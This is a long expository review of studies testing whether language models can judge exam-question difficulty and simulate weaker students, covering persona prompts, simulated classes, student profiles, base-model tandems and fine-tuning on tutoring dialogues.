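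A model's probabilities contain more information than its final answers. If a model gives the right option a probability of 99% on one question and 60% on another, it gets both right, but the second question was evidently harder for it. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 open models answer questions from the USMLE and from PANCE, the certifying exam for American physician assistants. The probability of the right option had a correlation of up to 0.33 with real difficulty on the USMLE and 0.39 on PANCE. The correctness of the final answer had a correlation of up to 0.27 on both exams.

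These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, since each comes from the best of 13 models. The most informative model on the USMLE had 24 billion parameters, although the study included models about five times that size. That fits the Rasch example, in which a less able test-taker reveals more about which question is harder.

### Telling a model to be a weak student

A model that solves problems well would still be useful if it could act as a weaker student when asked. Li and colleagues tried to get models to do this with prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency".

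Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, sometimes in the wrong direction. GPT-5 fell from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on all four exams when playing a weak student, rising from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT reading and writing.

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the previous one, repeated this test on the Cambridge questions with 42 models, including GPT-5.5. Each model answered as a low-, medium- and high-proficiency test-taker. Only eight models scored in the right order. Three scores can fall in six orders, so seven models would be expected to do this by chance if the prompts had no effect. On average, models scored only 0.56 percentage points higher as high-proficiency test-takers than as low-proficiency ones.

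A group of different models resembles a range of students better than one model given different roles does. The same team used the models' answers to estimate each question's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Among questions at the same level of English, estimates from 42 models given no role correlated at 0.21 with the real values. The correlation averaged about zero when the estimates came from a single model in four roles.

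The models were also better at reproducing how often students make each error than which students make it. The share of simulated test-takers who chose each wrong option had a correlation of 0.32 with the share of real ones. The correlation was only 0.09 on whether a wrong option attracts mainly weak students or also strong ones, which a teacher needs to know to help beginners.

Still, these prompts describe the student only as weak. Claude Opus 5 nearly always followed a specific misconception in Yeltekin's experiment, so models can answer wrongly when told which error to make. But they seem unable to turn the word "weak" into a plausible set of errors.

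Li and colleagues also used the student prompts when asking for difficulty ratings. Each role alone helped in some cases and hurt in others. But averaging a model's ratings over the plain prompt and the three student prompts raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

The researchers attribute this gain to averaging out noise, not to successful role-play. Some of it may come from a finer scale. On the SAT, a single rating can only be easy, medium or hard, but an average of four can fall in between, and the gains were larger on the two SAT exams (0.09 and 0.10) than on the medical exam (0.03). A finer scale would help explain why GPT-5 gained so much, since its ratings were crowded at the easy end. Averaging reduced its gap behind GPT-4.1 from 0.10 to 0.04. Averaging four answers to the plain prompt would show whether the student roles contribute anything.

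### Do newer models do better?

Models released since then still underestimate how hard questions are. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked several OpenAI models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labelled only three of the 65 hard questions as hard, and 57% of them as easy. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.40 with real difficulty, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1.

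Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which labelled 50% of the questions correctly at minimum reasoning effort, 39% at medium and 40% at high. Telling it to be a weak student helped it recognise hard questions, but Wang and colleagues conclude that such roles have limited benefit overall.

This study doesn't independently replicate the earlier one. The two teams overlap, and the tests of student roles use the same number of SAT questions and give the same baseline correlations for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as the earlier study.

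Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) got more encouraging results with newer models on medical questions. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, they asked 12 models to rate 201 USMLE questions and 158 PANCE questions on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | USMLE: correlation | USMLE: average rating | PANCE: correlation | PANCE: average rating |
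|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 25 | 0.49 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 19 | 0.42 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 39 | 0.45 | 30 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.32 | 29 | 0.40 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.13 | 55 | 0.32 | 40 |

Claude Opus 5's correlation of 0.44 on the USMLE is well above the average of 0.13 that Li and colleagues found on the same exam, and somewhat above GPT-5's 0.36. The gap with GPT-5 could be chance, because the margin of error is wide with 201 questions. In their companion study, Xiong and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.55 for a correlation of almost the same size on these questions.

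GPT-4.1 had no way of knowing how often the chemistry students failed, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 3.3 didn't need to know how able the test-takers were. They gave percentile ratings, which compare each question with the others, so their averages should be close to 50. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 on one exam and 12 on the other, and never rated a USMLE question above 68. Llama 3.3 averaged 55 on the USMLE, which is about right, but was poor at telling hard questions from easy ones. So the ability to get the average right is fairly separate from the ability to rank questions by difficulty.

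Evidence about real difficulty improved the average difficulty rating more than the ranking of questions. Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a further 466 USMLE questions with their real difficulties and had it write guidance on what makes a question hard. With this guidance, its average rating rose from 25 to 39, but its correlation with real difficulty stayed at 0.44. For the other four commercial models, the guidance made the correlation worse.

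When a model compares questions in pairs, it only has to pick the harder one, not estimate how hard each question is. In the companion study, Xiong and colleagues found that Gemma 4 did better with pairwise comparisons than with ratings, at 0.42 against 0.35 on USMLE questions and 0.44 against 0.41 on PANCE questions.

Medical exams may be a favourable case for predicting difficulty. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model rated the difficulty of questions it had written for three data science courses. Students gave 7,888 answers to 311 of these questions, and the model's ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with how hard the students found them.

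Models also seem too capable when they play people answering a questionnaire. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares real and simulated answers to questions about digital skills. On the questions about personal computers, people chose the lowest of the four answer categories 21.5% of the time, and simulated respondents chose it 0.18% of the time. On a scale fitted to the human answers, the average was 0.31 for people and 2.72 for simulated respondents. Under the simple Rasch model, the average simulated respondent would have a 92% chance of managing a task that the average person has a 50% chance of managing.

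### How well do human experts do?

Predicting difficulty is hard for people too, so none of these results shows that models are worse at it. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*. Three professors at the University of Groningen and two of Google's Gemini models estimated what share of students had correctly answered each of 112 true-or-false questions from two exams. Both groups saw the correct answers. The table shows rank correlations between their estimates and the real results.

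| Who estimated | Neural networks exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5, all questions at once | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Zotos and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 outperformed the professors. It did when it saw one question at a time, but when it could see the whole exam, as the professors could, it did worse than Professor 3 on both exams. Professor 3 also skipped 22 questions on unfamiliar concepts, which may have helped. The safest conclusion is that the professors and the model were both poor at this task. Predicting the average success rate from past exams for every question would have produced smaller errors than any of theirs, though neither the professors nor Gemini knew that average.

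The professors didn't consistently overestimate the students, contrary to what the curse of knowledge would predict. Their average errors went in both directions and never exceeded nine percentage points, whereas GPT-4.1 overestimated students in chemistry by 33 points. However, there were only three professors, and they had never taught the courses. True-or-false questions also leave less room for overestimating, because even a student who guesses will be right half the time.

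The best predictions came from having nine language models answer the questions themselves. A statistical model then learned from past results how their uncertainty related to students' success. The best versions reached correlations of 0.85 on one exam and 0.58 on the other, but these figures are very uncertain because each comes from only about a dozen held-out questions. Along with the medical results, they still suggest that a model's uncertainty while solving a problem provides information about human difficulty that its explicit ratings leave out.

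### Is it the same bias?

A leading explanation for why people misjudge beginners is that they project their own knowledge onto them. If a model did this question by question, it should rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right.

Li and colleagues tested whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model got wrong had a higher rating than one it got right. The average was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ratings had little to do with the models' own mistakes, so the models don't seem to be projecting their own experience when they rate difficulty.

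The evidence is weaker for the strongest models. GPT-5 scored highest, with 0.67 on average and 0.73 on the Cambridge questions, so its ratings were somewhat related to its errors. There were also few errors to compare, because GPT-5 was 94.6% accurate on the 667 medical questions and got only about 36 wrong.

The models also had the correct answers when they rated the questions but not when they solved them, so a question that a model would have got wrong may have looked easy. Seeing the answer caused the bias in the earnings experiment by Camerer and colleagues. Having the same models rate the same questions with and without the answers would show how much of the overestimate comes from the answer key.

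Projection could also be cruder. A model that can solve almost every problem might rate almost all of them as easy, with no link between its rating of a problem and whether it gets that problem wrong. This would explain why ratings bunch at the easy end, and perhaps why GPT-5's labels got worse when it reasoned for longer.

Some of the guidance that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Xiong and colleagues is consistent with this. After comparing its judgements of PANCE questions with real results, it cautioned against treating a question as easy because the fact it requires seems elementary to a language model. One question on that exam asks which condition rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of how the body handles copper, and courses rarely teach the connection. The question requires almost no reasoning, so it is easy for a solver that already knows the fact.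 The model's account of its own errors is plausible, but it doesn't prove what caused them.

The idea that experts overlook steps they perform automatically applies less well to language models. A human expert may no longer notice deciding which operation comes first, but a reasoning model often writes that decision out. In the chemistry study, GPT-4.1 spelled out far more steps than the students did. If it still can't predict which step a student will get wrong, that is probably not because it skipped steps.

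Models may rank questions using general beliefs about what makes a question hard. The algebra teachers' rankings matched their textbooks much better than their students' results, and models could pick up similar beliefs from text. In the data science courses, the model's difficulty ratings followed its own labels for the kind of thinking each question required, but not students' results. Chen and colleagues found a similar reliance on surface features when models estimated discrimination. For 19 of the 42 models, the estimates tended to be higher when actual discrimination was lower and when the reading passage was longer.

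Such shared beliefs would explain why strong models agree with each other more than with students. The Groningen professors' estimates also correlated moderately with one another, which suggests that they too shared an idea of what should be hard. If shared beliefs are the main cause, a model's blind spot is more like the algebra teachers' mistaken theory of learning than the song tappers' inability to ignore the tune.

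## Whether prompting removes the blind spot

Developers can try to improve a simulated student without retraining the model by changing the prompt's description of the learner. The simplest prompts give a school grade. Others describe a skill level, state a misconception or include the student's past work. A longer prompt doesn't always help, since GPT-4.1's forecasts for the chemistry students became less accurate when the prompt included the whole problem. Specific information about the student seems more useful.

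### An average fourth-grader

Telling a model to be a weak student barely changed its accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) instead told models which school grade to imitate. They gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, about half in mathematics and half in reading. American students in grades 4, 8 and 12 had already answered the questions.

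The Rasch model let the researchers compare models with pupils. They first estimated each question's difficulty from p, the share of pupils who got it right:

difficulty = log((1 − p) / p)

The researchers then found the ability level that best fitted each model's answers and converted it to a percentile, where the average pupil in the grade scores 50.

With no grade in the prompt, most models scored far above the average pupil. The researchers then tried three prompts for each grade:

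- The shortest told the model that it was an average student in that grade.
- A longer one added that its reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should reflect the grade.
- The most detailed one told it to consider first whether an average student would probably get the question right. If so, it should answer correctly, and if not, it should give the student's most likely wrong answer.

The table shows five models' percentiles before and after the prompt named a grade.

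| Model | Mathematics, grade 4 | Mathematics, grade 8 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 94.9 → 53.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 |
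| Mistral, 7 billion | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 |

Naming a grade in the prompt barely changed the scores of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but it lowered Qwen2.5's from far above the average pupil's to far below. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored close to average in grade 4 mathematics and near the bottom in grade 8. The most detailed prompt changed scores the most but didn't always bring them closest to the average.

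Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt matched average pupils across subjects and grades. That may be slightly too strict for Mistral, which scored between the 49th and 69th percentiles on all six tests when the prompt named a grade. Under one of the researchers' own guidelines, a model is acceptable if it scores within one unit of the average on the ability scale, roughly between the 16th and 84th percentiles. But Mistral was already close to average in mathematics without a grade in the prompt, so much of the match comes from its weakness in mathematics.

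We could learn little about a language model's errors from even a perfect percentile. In the Rasch model, estimated ability depends only on how many questions someone gets right, so a language model that failed only the ten easiest questions would get the same percentile as one that failed only the ten hardest.

The most detailed prompt also has a flaw that better judgement would not fix, because it produces only the most likely answer to each question. Pupils of the same average ability fail different questions, and this method leaves that variation out. Suppose a test has ten questions and 60% of pupils get each one right, so the average score is six. Given these figures, a model would predict that an average student would probably succeed on every question, and it would score ten. If only 40% of pupils got each question right, it would score zero.

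### Three hundred pupils at once

Simulating a whole class avoids this problem, because the pupils can give different answers to the same question. Acquaye and colleagues built each class from the testing programme's four skill levels, with 25% of pupils below basic, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. For each pupil, they gave the model the grade, the topic and a description of the skill level, and told it to forget completely that it was an AI. They used the share of the class that answered correctly as the predicted success rate. For example, if the four groups got a question right 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, the prediction would be about 57%.

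On average, the simulated pupils behaved as their descriptions implied. Those at higher levels got more questions right, and those at lower levels hedged more. One explained an answer by saying, "I just picked 15 because it seemed like it could fit".

The table shows how well different set-ups' predictions correlated with real pupils' success rates.

| Set-up | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
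| Three best Gemma models combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| All ten models averaged | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters, 300 pupils | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| The same model, 50 pupils without names | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The same model, 50 pupils with varied names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, 300 pupils | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, 300 pupils | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

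The highest figures, 0.75 to 0.82, come from combining three models that were chosen after they had done well on the same questions. That inflates the result, but not by much, since averaging all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74.

The correlation fell much further, to 0.31, when the smaller Gemma 2 model was tested on 150 questions from another source, the British mathematics platform Eedi. A model trained on real pupils' results from the same set of questions did slightly worse, at 0.28, so these questions may just be hard to predict. Still, test designers should not count on a correlation of 0.8 for new questions.

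Varied first names helped at least as much as making the class six times larger, but it is unclear why. Different names make each prompt slightly different, which could produce more varied answers. Names also carry stereotypes about ethnicity and gender, and Acquaye and colleagues can't rule out that these affected the results. When every pupil in a class had the same name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name.

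Acquaye and colleagues also report that models weaker at mathematics made better classes. The smaller Gemma 2 model solved 72% of the questions itself, and the larger Qwen2.5 model solved 93%. But Llama 3.1, which solved 81%, made the worst class in the table, while the largest Gemma 3 model, which solved 83%, had correlations of at least 0.70 in every grade. Some other feature of the Gemma models may matter as much as weakness at mathematics.

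### Why a class can succeed where a single estimate fails

The models' direct estimates of success rates barely correlated with the real rates, even when Acquaye and colleagues averaged ten estimates per question. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the class's advantage.

A simulated class may work because it reveals how hard each question is for the model. To simulate hundreds of pupils, the model answers each question hundreds of times under different instructions, and it presumably makes more mistakes on questions that are harder for it. Xiong and colleagues similarly got information about difficulty from the probability that a model assigned to the right option. If this explanation is correct, the method can work without an accurate picture of how children think, provided that the same questions are hard for children and the model. The explanation would also account for why a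 model that solves almost everything tends to simulate a less useful class.

A simulated class can therefore accurately rank questions by difficulty even if none of its members resembles a child. Suppose 80% of real pupils solve one question and 40% solve another. If each simulated pupil answered correctly at random with those probabilities, the class would predict both figures, although no pupil in it would have any consistent knowledge. This fits the finding that simulated classes are poor at predicting real pupils' most common wrong answers.

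The gap between direct estimates and simulated classes may be unusually wide in this study. GPT-4o's direct estimates had a correlation of at most 0.15 here, but Li and colleagues found 0.55 for the same model on SAT mathematics. Li's team asked for a rating instead of a percentage and gave the model the correct answer, which could explain some of the difference.

### The competence paradox

A description of what pupils at a basic level can do gives a model more information than the word "weak" does. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* argues that developers should specify a simulated learner's knowledge much more precisely.

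The paper's argument starts from the competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject, even though it cannot remove what it learned in training. Expert methods therefore still shape its answers when the prompt asks for a novice. Its wrong answers may be expert solutions with a superficial mistake added, rather than the result of a misconception.

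The paper sets three requirements for a simulated student. Take a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger:

- The simulated child should make the error on every problem where the rule causes one.
- The child's explanations should follow from the same rule and stay the same when a tutor rewords the question.
- The child should still get 58 − 23 right, because the faulty rule works there, and should not use methods that a child of that age hasn't learned.

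So that other people can check this, the paper wants every developer to publish an "epistemic state specification". This states what the learner can draw on, such as facts, methods and aids, where the learner's systematic errors come from, and what changes the learner's knowledge during a lesson, if anything does. The paper defines five levels of detail:

| Level | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|
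| E0 | Nothing about the learner's knowledge or errors |
| E1 | A fixed set of skills, facts or types of error |
| E2 | Knowledge that grows with an outside signal, such as the lesson number |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions or incomplete procedures that cause the errors |
| E4 | Knowledge, and changes in it, fitted to records of real learners |

The prompt "You are a weak student" would be E0, and the prompts in Yeltekin's programming experiment, which stated a misconception, would be close to E3. Models followed Yeltekin's prompts far more closely than they followed the weak-student prompts.

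That comparison supports the proposal but doesn't test it, because the experiments used different models and questions. The paper reports no experiments, and Yeltekin's questions did not test whether a misconception survives a long conversation. Yeltekin's result also suggests that the paradox is weaker than it sounds, because Claude Opus 5 could usually give the wrong answer even when it knew the right one.

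Detailed specifications also depend on their writer's judgment of beginners, so a teacher who misjudges beginners will specify the wrong kind of student. The algebra teachers in Nathan and Koedinger's study would probably have specified a student who could solve equations but not word problems.

### A profile from forty past exercises

A developer can avoid some of that guesswork by building the specification from what a student has done. *Embracing Imperfection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for students learning Python on an online programming platform. The study collected 50 exercises from each of 100 students. Each student had completed all 50 within a week, so that the student's knowledge would not change much. Ten annotators described what the student had done in each exercise. The model was given the first 40 exercises and had to simulate the student's work on the other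 ten.

The method has three stages, all run by the same language model:

1. The model lists the concepts that each past exercise requires, such as loops or recursion, and marks the student's grasp of each as good or bad. It then combines these marks into a summary for each concept.
2. For a new exercise, the model finds the five most relevant concepts and the past exercise that shares the most of them. From these it predicts whether the student will succeed and describes any likely mistake.
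3. The model writes a program to fit that description. It produces two revised versions, scores how well each fits, keeps the better one and repeats this up to three times.

Retrieving past work by concept matters because exercises with similar wording can require different knowledge. A program that doubles a number and one that calculates its factorial have nearly the same description, but a student who can write the first may not be able to write the second.

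The main experiment used 15 of the students. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether a student would solve an exercise. The simpler methods included choosing a similar past exercise or giving the student's general level.

| Model | Best simpler method | Profile of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 43% | 61% |
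| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 56% |

GPT-4o's predictions improved far more than the other models' did. The test included only 150 predictions, ten exercises for each of fifteen students, so the small gains for Claude and GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. Several of the simpler methods used for comparison did worse than a coin toss, so they are a weak standard. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because they evaluate their own drafts better. But the models write drafts only after making their predictions, so better evaluation of drafts can't explain why GPT-4o's predictions improved so much more than Claude's.

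GPT-4o's accuracy was lower, at 66%, when it had only the separate marks from each exercise, without the summaries of each concept. Accuracy also rose with the number of past exercises, and was still rising at 40.

The repeated revision contributed less. Undergraduates who knew Python rated how well GPT-4o's programs matched the students' from 1 to 5. The full method scored 3.75, and using the same profile but only one draft scored 3.70. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from specifying which mistake to make, which fits the evidence that models can make an error once someone describes it.

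Weaker students were harder to simulate, though they are the ones a tutor would most want help with. A correct program is a good imitation of a strong student's work, but imitating a struggling student requires making a particular mistake.

### Java mistakes that pass for real

Prompting seems to work better when the model doesn't have to imitate anyone in particular. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues asked five models for mistakes that a student might plausibly make. They compared the results with 74,080 different wrong programs written for 37 exercises in an introductory Java course. Each synthetic program had to compile and contain exactly one logic error.

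The researchers tried three prompts. One asked for the programs directly, another had the model describe the intended slip first, and the third added a critic that sent programs back for revision. They counted how many structural changes would turn each synthetic program into the nearest student program. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match.

| Model | Direct | Slip described first | Critic and revision |
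|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 40 | 34 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 20 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 87 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 101 | 81 |

No prompt was best for every model, and revision made GPT-4o's programs much less like students'. Counting structural changes can't show whether GPT-5's high numbers come from unusual mistakes or just from longer or more elaborate code.

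Two annotators then judged 401 programs without knowing which ones students had written. They took 84% of Claude's programs for human work and rated Claude's programs more plausible than the students', at 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78. This is good evidence that individual programs looked natural. Keramati and colleagues also call the errors indistinguishable from real ones, but they don't report how often the annotators took the students' programs for human work. If that figure was also 84%, the annotators were guessing, but if it was 99%, for example, they could tell some of the programs apart.

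As a group, the synthetic errors clearly differed from the students', and Keramati and colleagues describe the model as an "idealized novice". Wrong conditions and mistakes at boundaries, such as running a loop one time too many, made up 68% of Claude's errors and 37% of the students'. Another 28% of the students' programs fitted no named category, compared with 7% of Claude's. Some of these student programs had several faults, and others took the wrong approach entirely.

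Some of this tidiness comes from the instructions, which required exactly one error. The annotators also gave higher ratings to programs with a single recognisable misconception, so the ratings partly measure how well a mistake fits an expert's idea of a beginner. A simulated student could score well because it shares the annotators' blind spot.

The models' programs matched real student programs less closely on exercises with more student attempts, which the researchers used as a sign of difficulty. This happened even though those exercises had more student programs to compare against, which should have made a close match easier to find. Longer solutions might explain part of the decline, since they leave more room for structural differences. Claude's programs stayed closest to the students' at every difficulty level.

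### Letting a base model write

All the prompts so far ask an assistant to pretend. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model is a better starting point, because it has learned to continue text by many different people. They treat it as a mixture of possible authors:

P(next line | conversation) = Σ P(author | conversation) × P(next line | author, conversation)

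The sum runs over every kind of author who could have written the conversation so far. Here "author" includes the person's beliefs and mood as well as their identity.

Some invented numbers show how this could help with a student. Suppose a page contains "52 − 27 =", and there is a 90% chance that the writer subtracts correctly and a 10% chance that the writer always takes the smaller digit from the larger. The first kind of writer writes 35 only 1% of the time, and the second 95% of the time. The model should assign 35 a probability of about 10%.

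Now suppose the same writer has already put 37 for 41 − 18. Someone with the faulty rule is much more likely to give that answer. This one answer therefore raises the probability that the writer has the faulty rule from 10% to 91%, and the probability of 35 to 87%, without anyone naming the misconception.

A label such as "nine-year-old" helps much less, because most nine-year-olds don't have this exact rule. The label also leaves the child's other traits unspecified, so two runs with only that label may produce answers that fit two different children. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because the label doesn't specify one child. To simulate the same child across runs, the developer has to add each new detail to the prompt. This account is consistent with Binz and colleagues' study, in which demographic descriptions had almost no effect.

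According to Kang and colleagues, tuning weakens this kind of inference because it trains the model to use one consistent voice, whatever the conversation suggests about the speaker.

Their experiments tested whether base models continue real people's conversations better than tuned ones do. They used seven pairs of models and five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and trip planning. Each model wrote a person's next message. A measure called MAUVE compared the whole set of model messages with the real ones, and a score of 1 would mean the two sets were indistinguishable by that measure. On Reddit, the three larger base models scored 0.96 to 0.97, and their tuned versions scored 0.77 to 0.90.

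In one trip-planning conversation, the person being simulated had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The tuned model replied that it was good and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe during the pandemic. Messages from tuned models contained 2.8 to 6.6 wishes on average, compared with 0.9 for people.

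These experiments support using a base model, but they don't directly compare a label with a sample of dialogue, because every model saw the conversation so far. The case for using dialogue instead of a label rests mainly on the theory and earlier studies.

Base models also sometimes go off topic or stop following the person's request. Kang and colleagues therefore propose having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model select one. The tuned model isn't allowed to change the wording, so it can't add its own style.

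The results depend on which models are paired and on the task. When a Mistral base model wrote candidate messages and a Qwen3 model selected among them, the pair scored 0.93 on Reddit, slightly below the base model alone. On conversations about booking restaurants and other services, the same pair scored 0.87, well above the base model's 0.67. But replacing Mistral with a Qwen3 base model gave only 0.40 on those conversations, although that base model scored 0.71 by itself. The model that writes the messages matters, because a tuned Qwen3 model selecting from its own messages scored 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on the booking conversations.

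None of the five collections consists of students learning a subject, and Kang and colleagues expect base models to have difficulty with students. They write that base models, like tuned ones, have trouble "unknowing" things, and that they reproduce many typical human errors but usually less often than people make them. They give no figures for this. If they are right, tuning can't be the whole cause of the blind spot, because models make too few mistakes even before tuning.

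A version of the tandem now being explored would correct how often simulated students use a given fact or method. The tuned model would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows it. If the base model used it in a message, the tuned model would accept the message with that probability, and otherwise have the base model try again without it. With an estimate of 30%, for example, about three in ten simulated students would get to use the method. This depends on the tuned model estimating accurately what beginners know, and GPT-4.1's forecasts for the chemistry students were hardly better than guessing.

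## Whether fine-tuning on student data removes it

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself, so it could teach a model what learners say and get wrong. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on records of real students. It uses the same penalty as pre-training, but the model has to predict only the student's words, given the problem and the dialogue so far. If the student gave a wrong answer, a model that assigns a high probability to the right one gets a large penalty, whereas developers train assistants to give the right answer.

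### Real tutoring dialogues

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models this way, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The data were online chats from the Eedi platform, in which trained tutors helped British middle-school pupils with multiple-choice mathematics problems. The researchers trained on 1,147 dialogues and tested on 382 others. Dialogues averaged about 23 turns, and student turns averaged only four words.

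The fine-tuned model was then trained further with preference tuning. It wrote four candidate replies for each student turn, a program scored each one on how closely it resembled what the student really said, and training made the better-scoring replies more probable. Developers use the same mathematics to tune an assistant, but here a reply did not score higher for being correct and helpful unless the student's reply was too.

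The score was the average of seven measures:

- **Conversational move:** whether the reply does the same thing as the student's, such as answering, asking for information or saying "I don't understand".
- **Correctness:** whether the two replies are both right or both wrong.
- **Error:** when the student was wrong, whether the simulated student made the same mistake.
- **Knowledge:** whether the reply changes a separate model's estimate of the student's skills by a similar amount.
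- **Meaning:** how similar the embeddings of the two replies are.
- **Wording:** how many words the replies share, taking their order into account.
- **Tutor's response:** how probable the reply makes what the tutor said next.

For comparison, the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a student, with or without a personality profile or an example dialogue. They also tried GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before replying and had a description of the scoring criteria. Finally, they gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the dialogue it was simulating, including the student's mistakes. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model and three of the prompts.

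| Measure | Fine-tuned | Also preference-tuned | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational move | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Correctness | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Error | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Knowledge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Meaning | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wording | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
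| Tutor's response | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved style and conversational behaviour, even though the tuned models were probably far smaller than the prompted ones. When a tutor offered to leave a pupil to enter the answer, the pupil wrote "yes". A fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

The tuned models' replies were too short. After preference tuning, the larger model averaged 2.3 words a turn, compared with 4.1 for real pupils and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 with an example dialogue. The tuned models always gave their most probable reply, which was seldom a longer one because 62% of real turns are three words or fewer. They also hardly ever asked questions, perhaps for the same reason, whereas the prompted models asked too many.

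### The right tone with the wrong mistake

Fine-tuning helped much less with the students' errors. Across both model sizes, the tuned models made the student's actual mistake 5 to 8% of the time, compared with 1 to 3% for ordinary prompts and 19% for the prompt with the summary. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 908 wrong answers, of which the best tuned model matched 74 and the best ordinary prompt matched 29.

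In one of the successes, the pupil had to find the number that gives 1/6 when multiplied by 5/8. The tutor asked what the inverse operation would be, and the pupil wrote "5/8 divided by 1/6?", which is the right operation with the numbers in the wrong order. The larger preference-tuned model wrote the same thing without the question mark. GPT-4.1 correctly suggested dividing 1/6 by 5/8, and GPT-5 mini solved the whole problem to get 4/15.

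A simulated student can miss the real error by answering correctly or by making a different mistake, and the error score penalizes both equally. Correct answers explain at least some of the misses, because all the methods overestimated how often pupils were right. The tuned models came closer to the real rate than the prompted ones, but the prompted models scored slightly higher on correctness. Pupils were right more often than wrong, so a model that nearly always answers correctly will agree with them fairly often, and an expert blind spot can therefore improve its correctness score.

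Preference tuning lowered the error score from 8.2% to 5.8% for the smaller model and from 6.6% to 5.3% for the larger one. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the reward came too rarely. If each of the four candidates had an independent 7% chance of containing the pupil's mistake, about three-quarters of turns would have no such candidate to reward. Rewarding only the error match raised the score from 5.1% to 5.6% on a smaller test set, or by about one answer.

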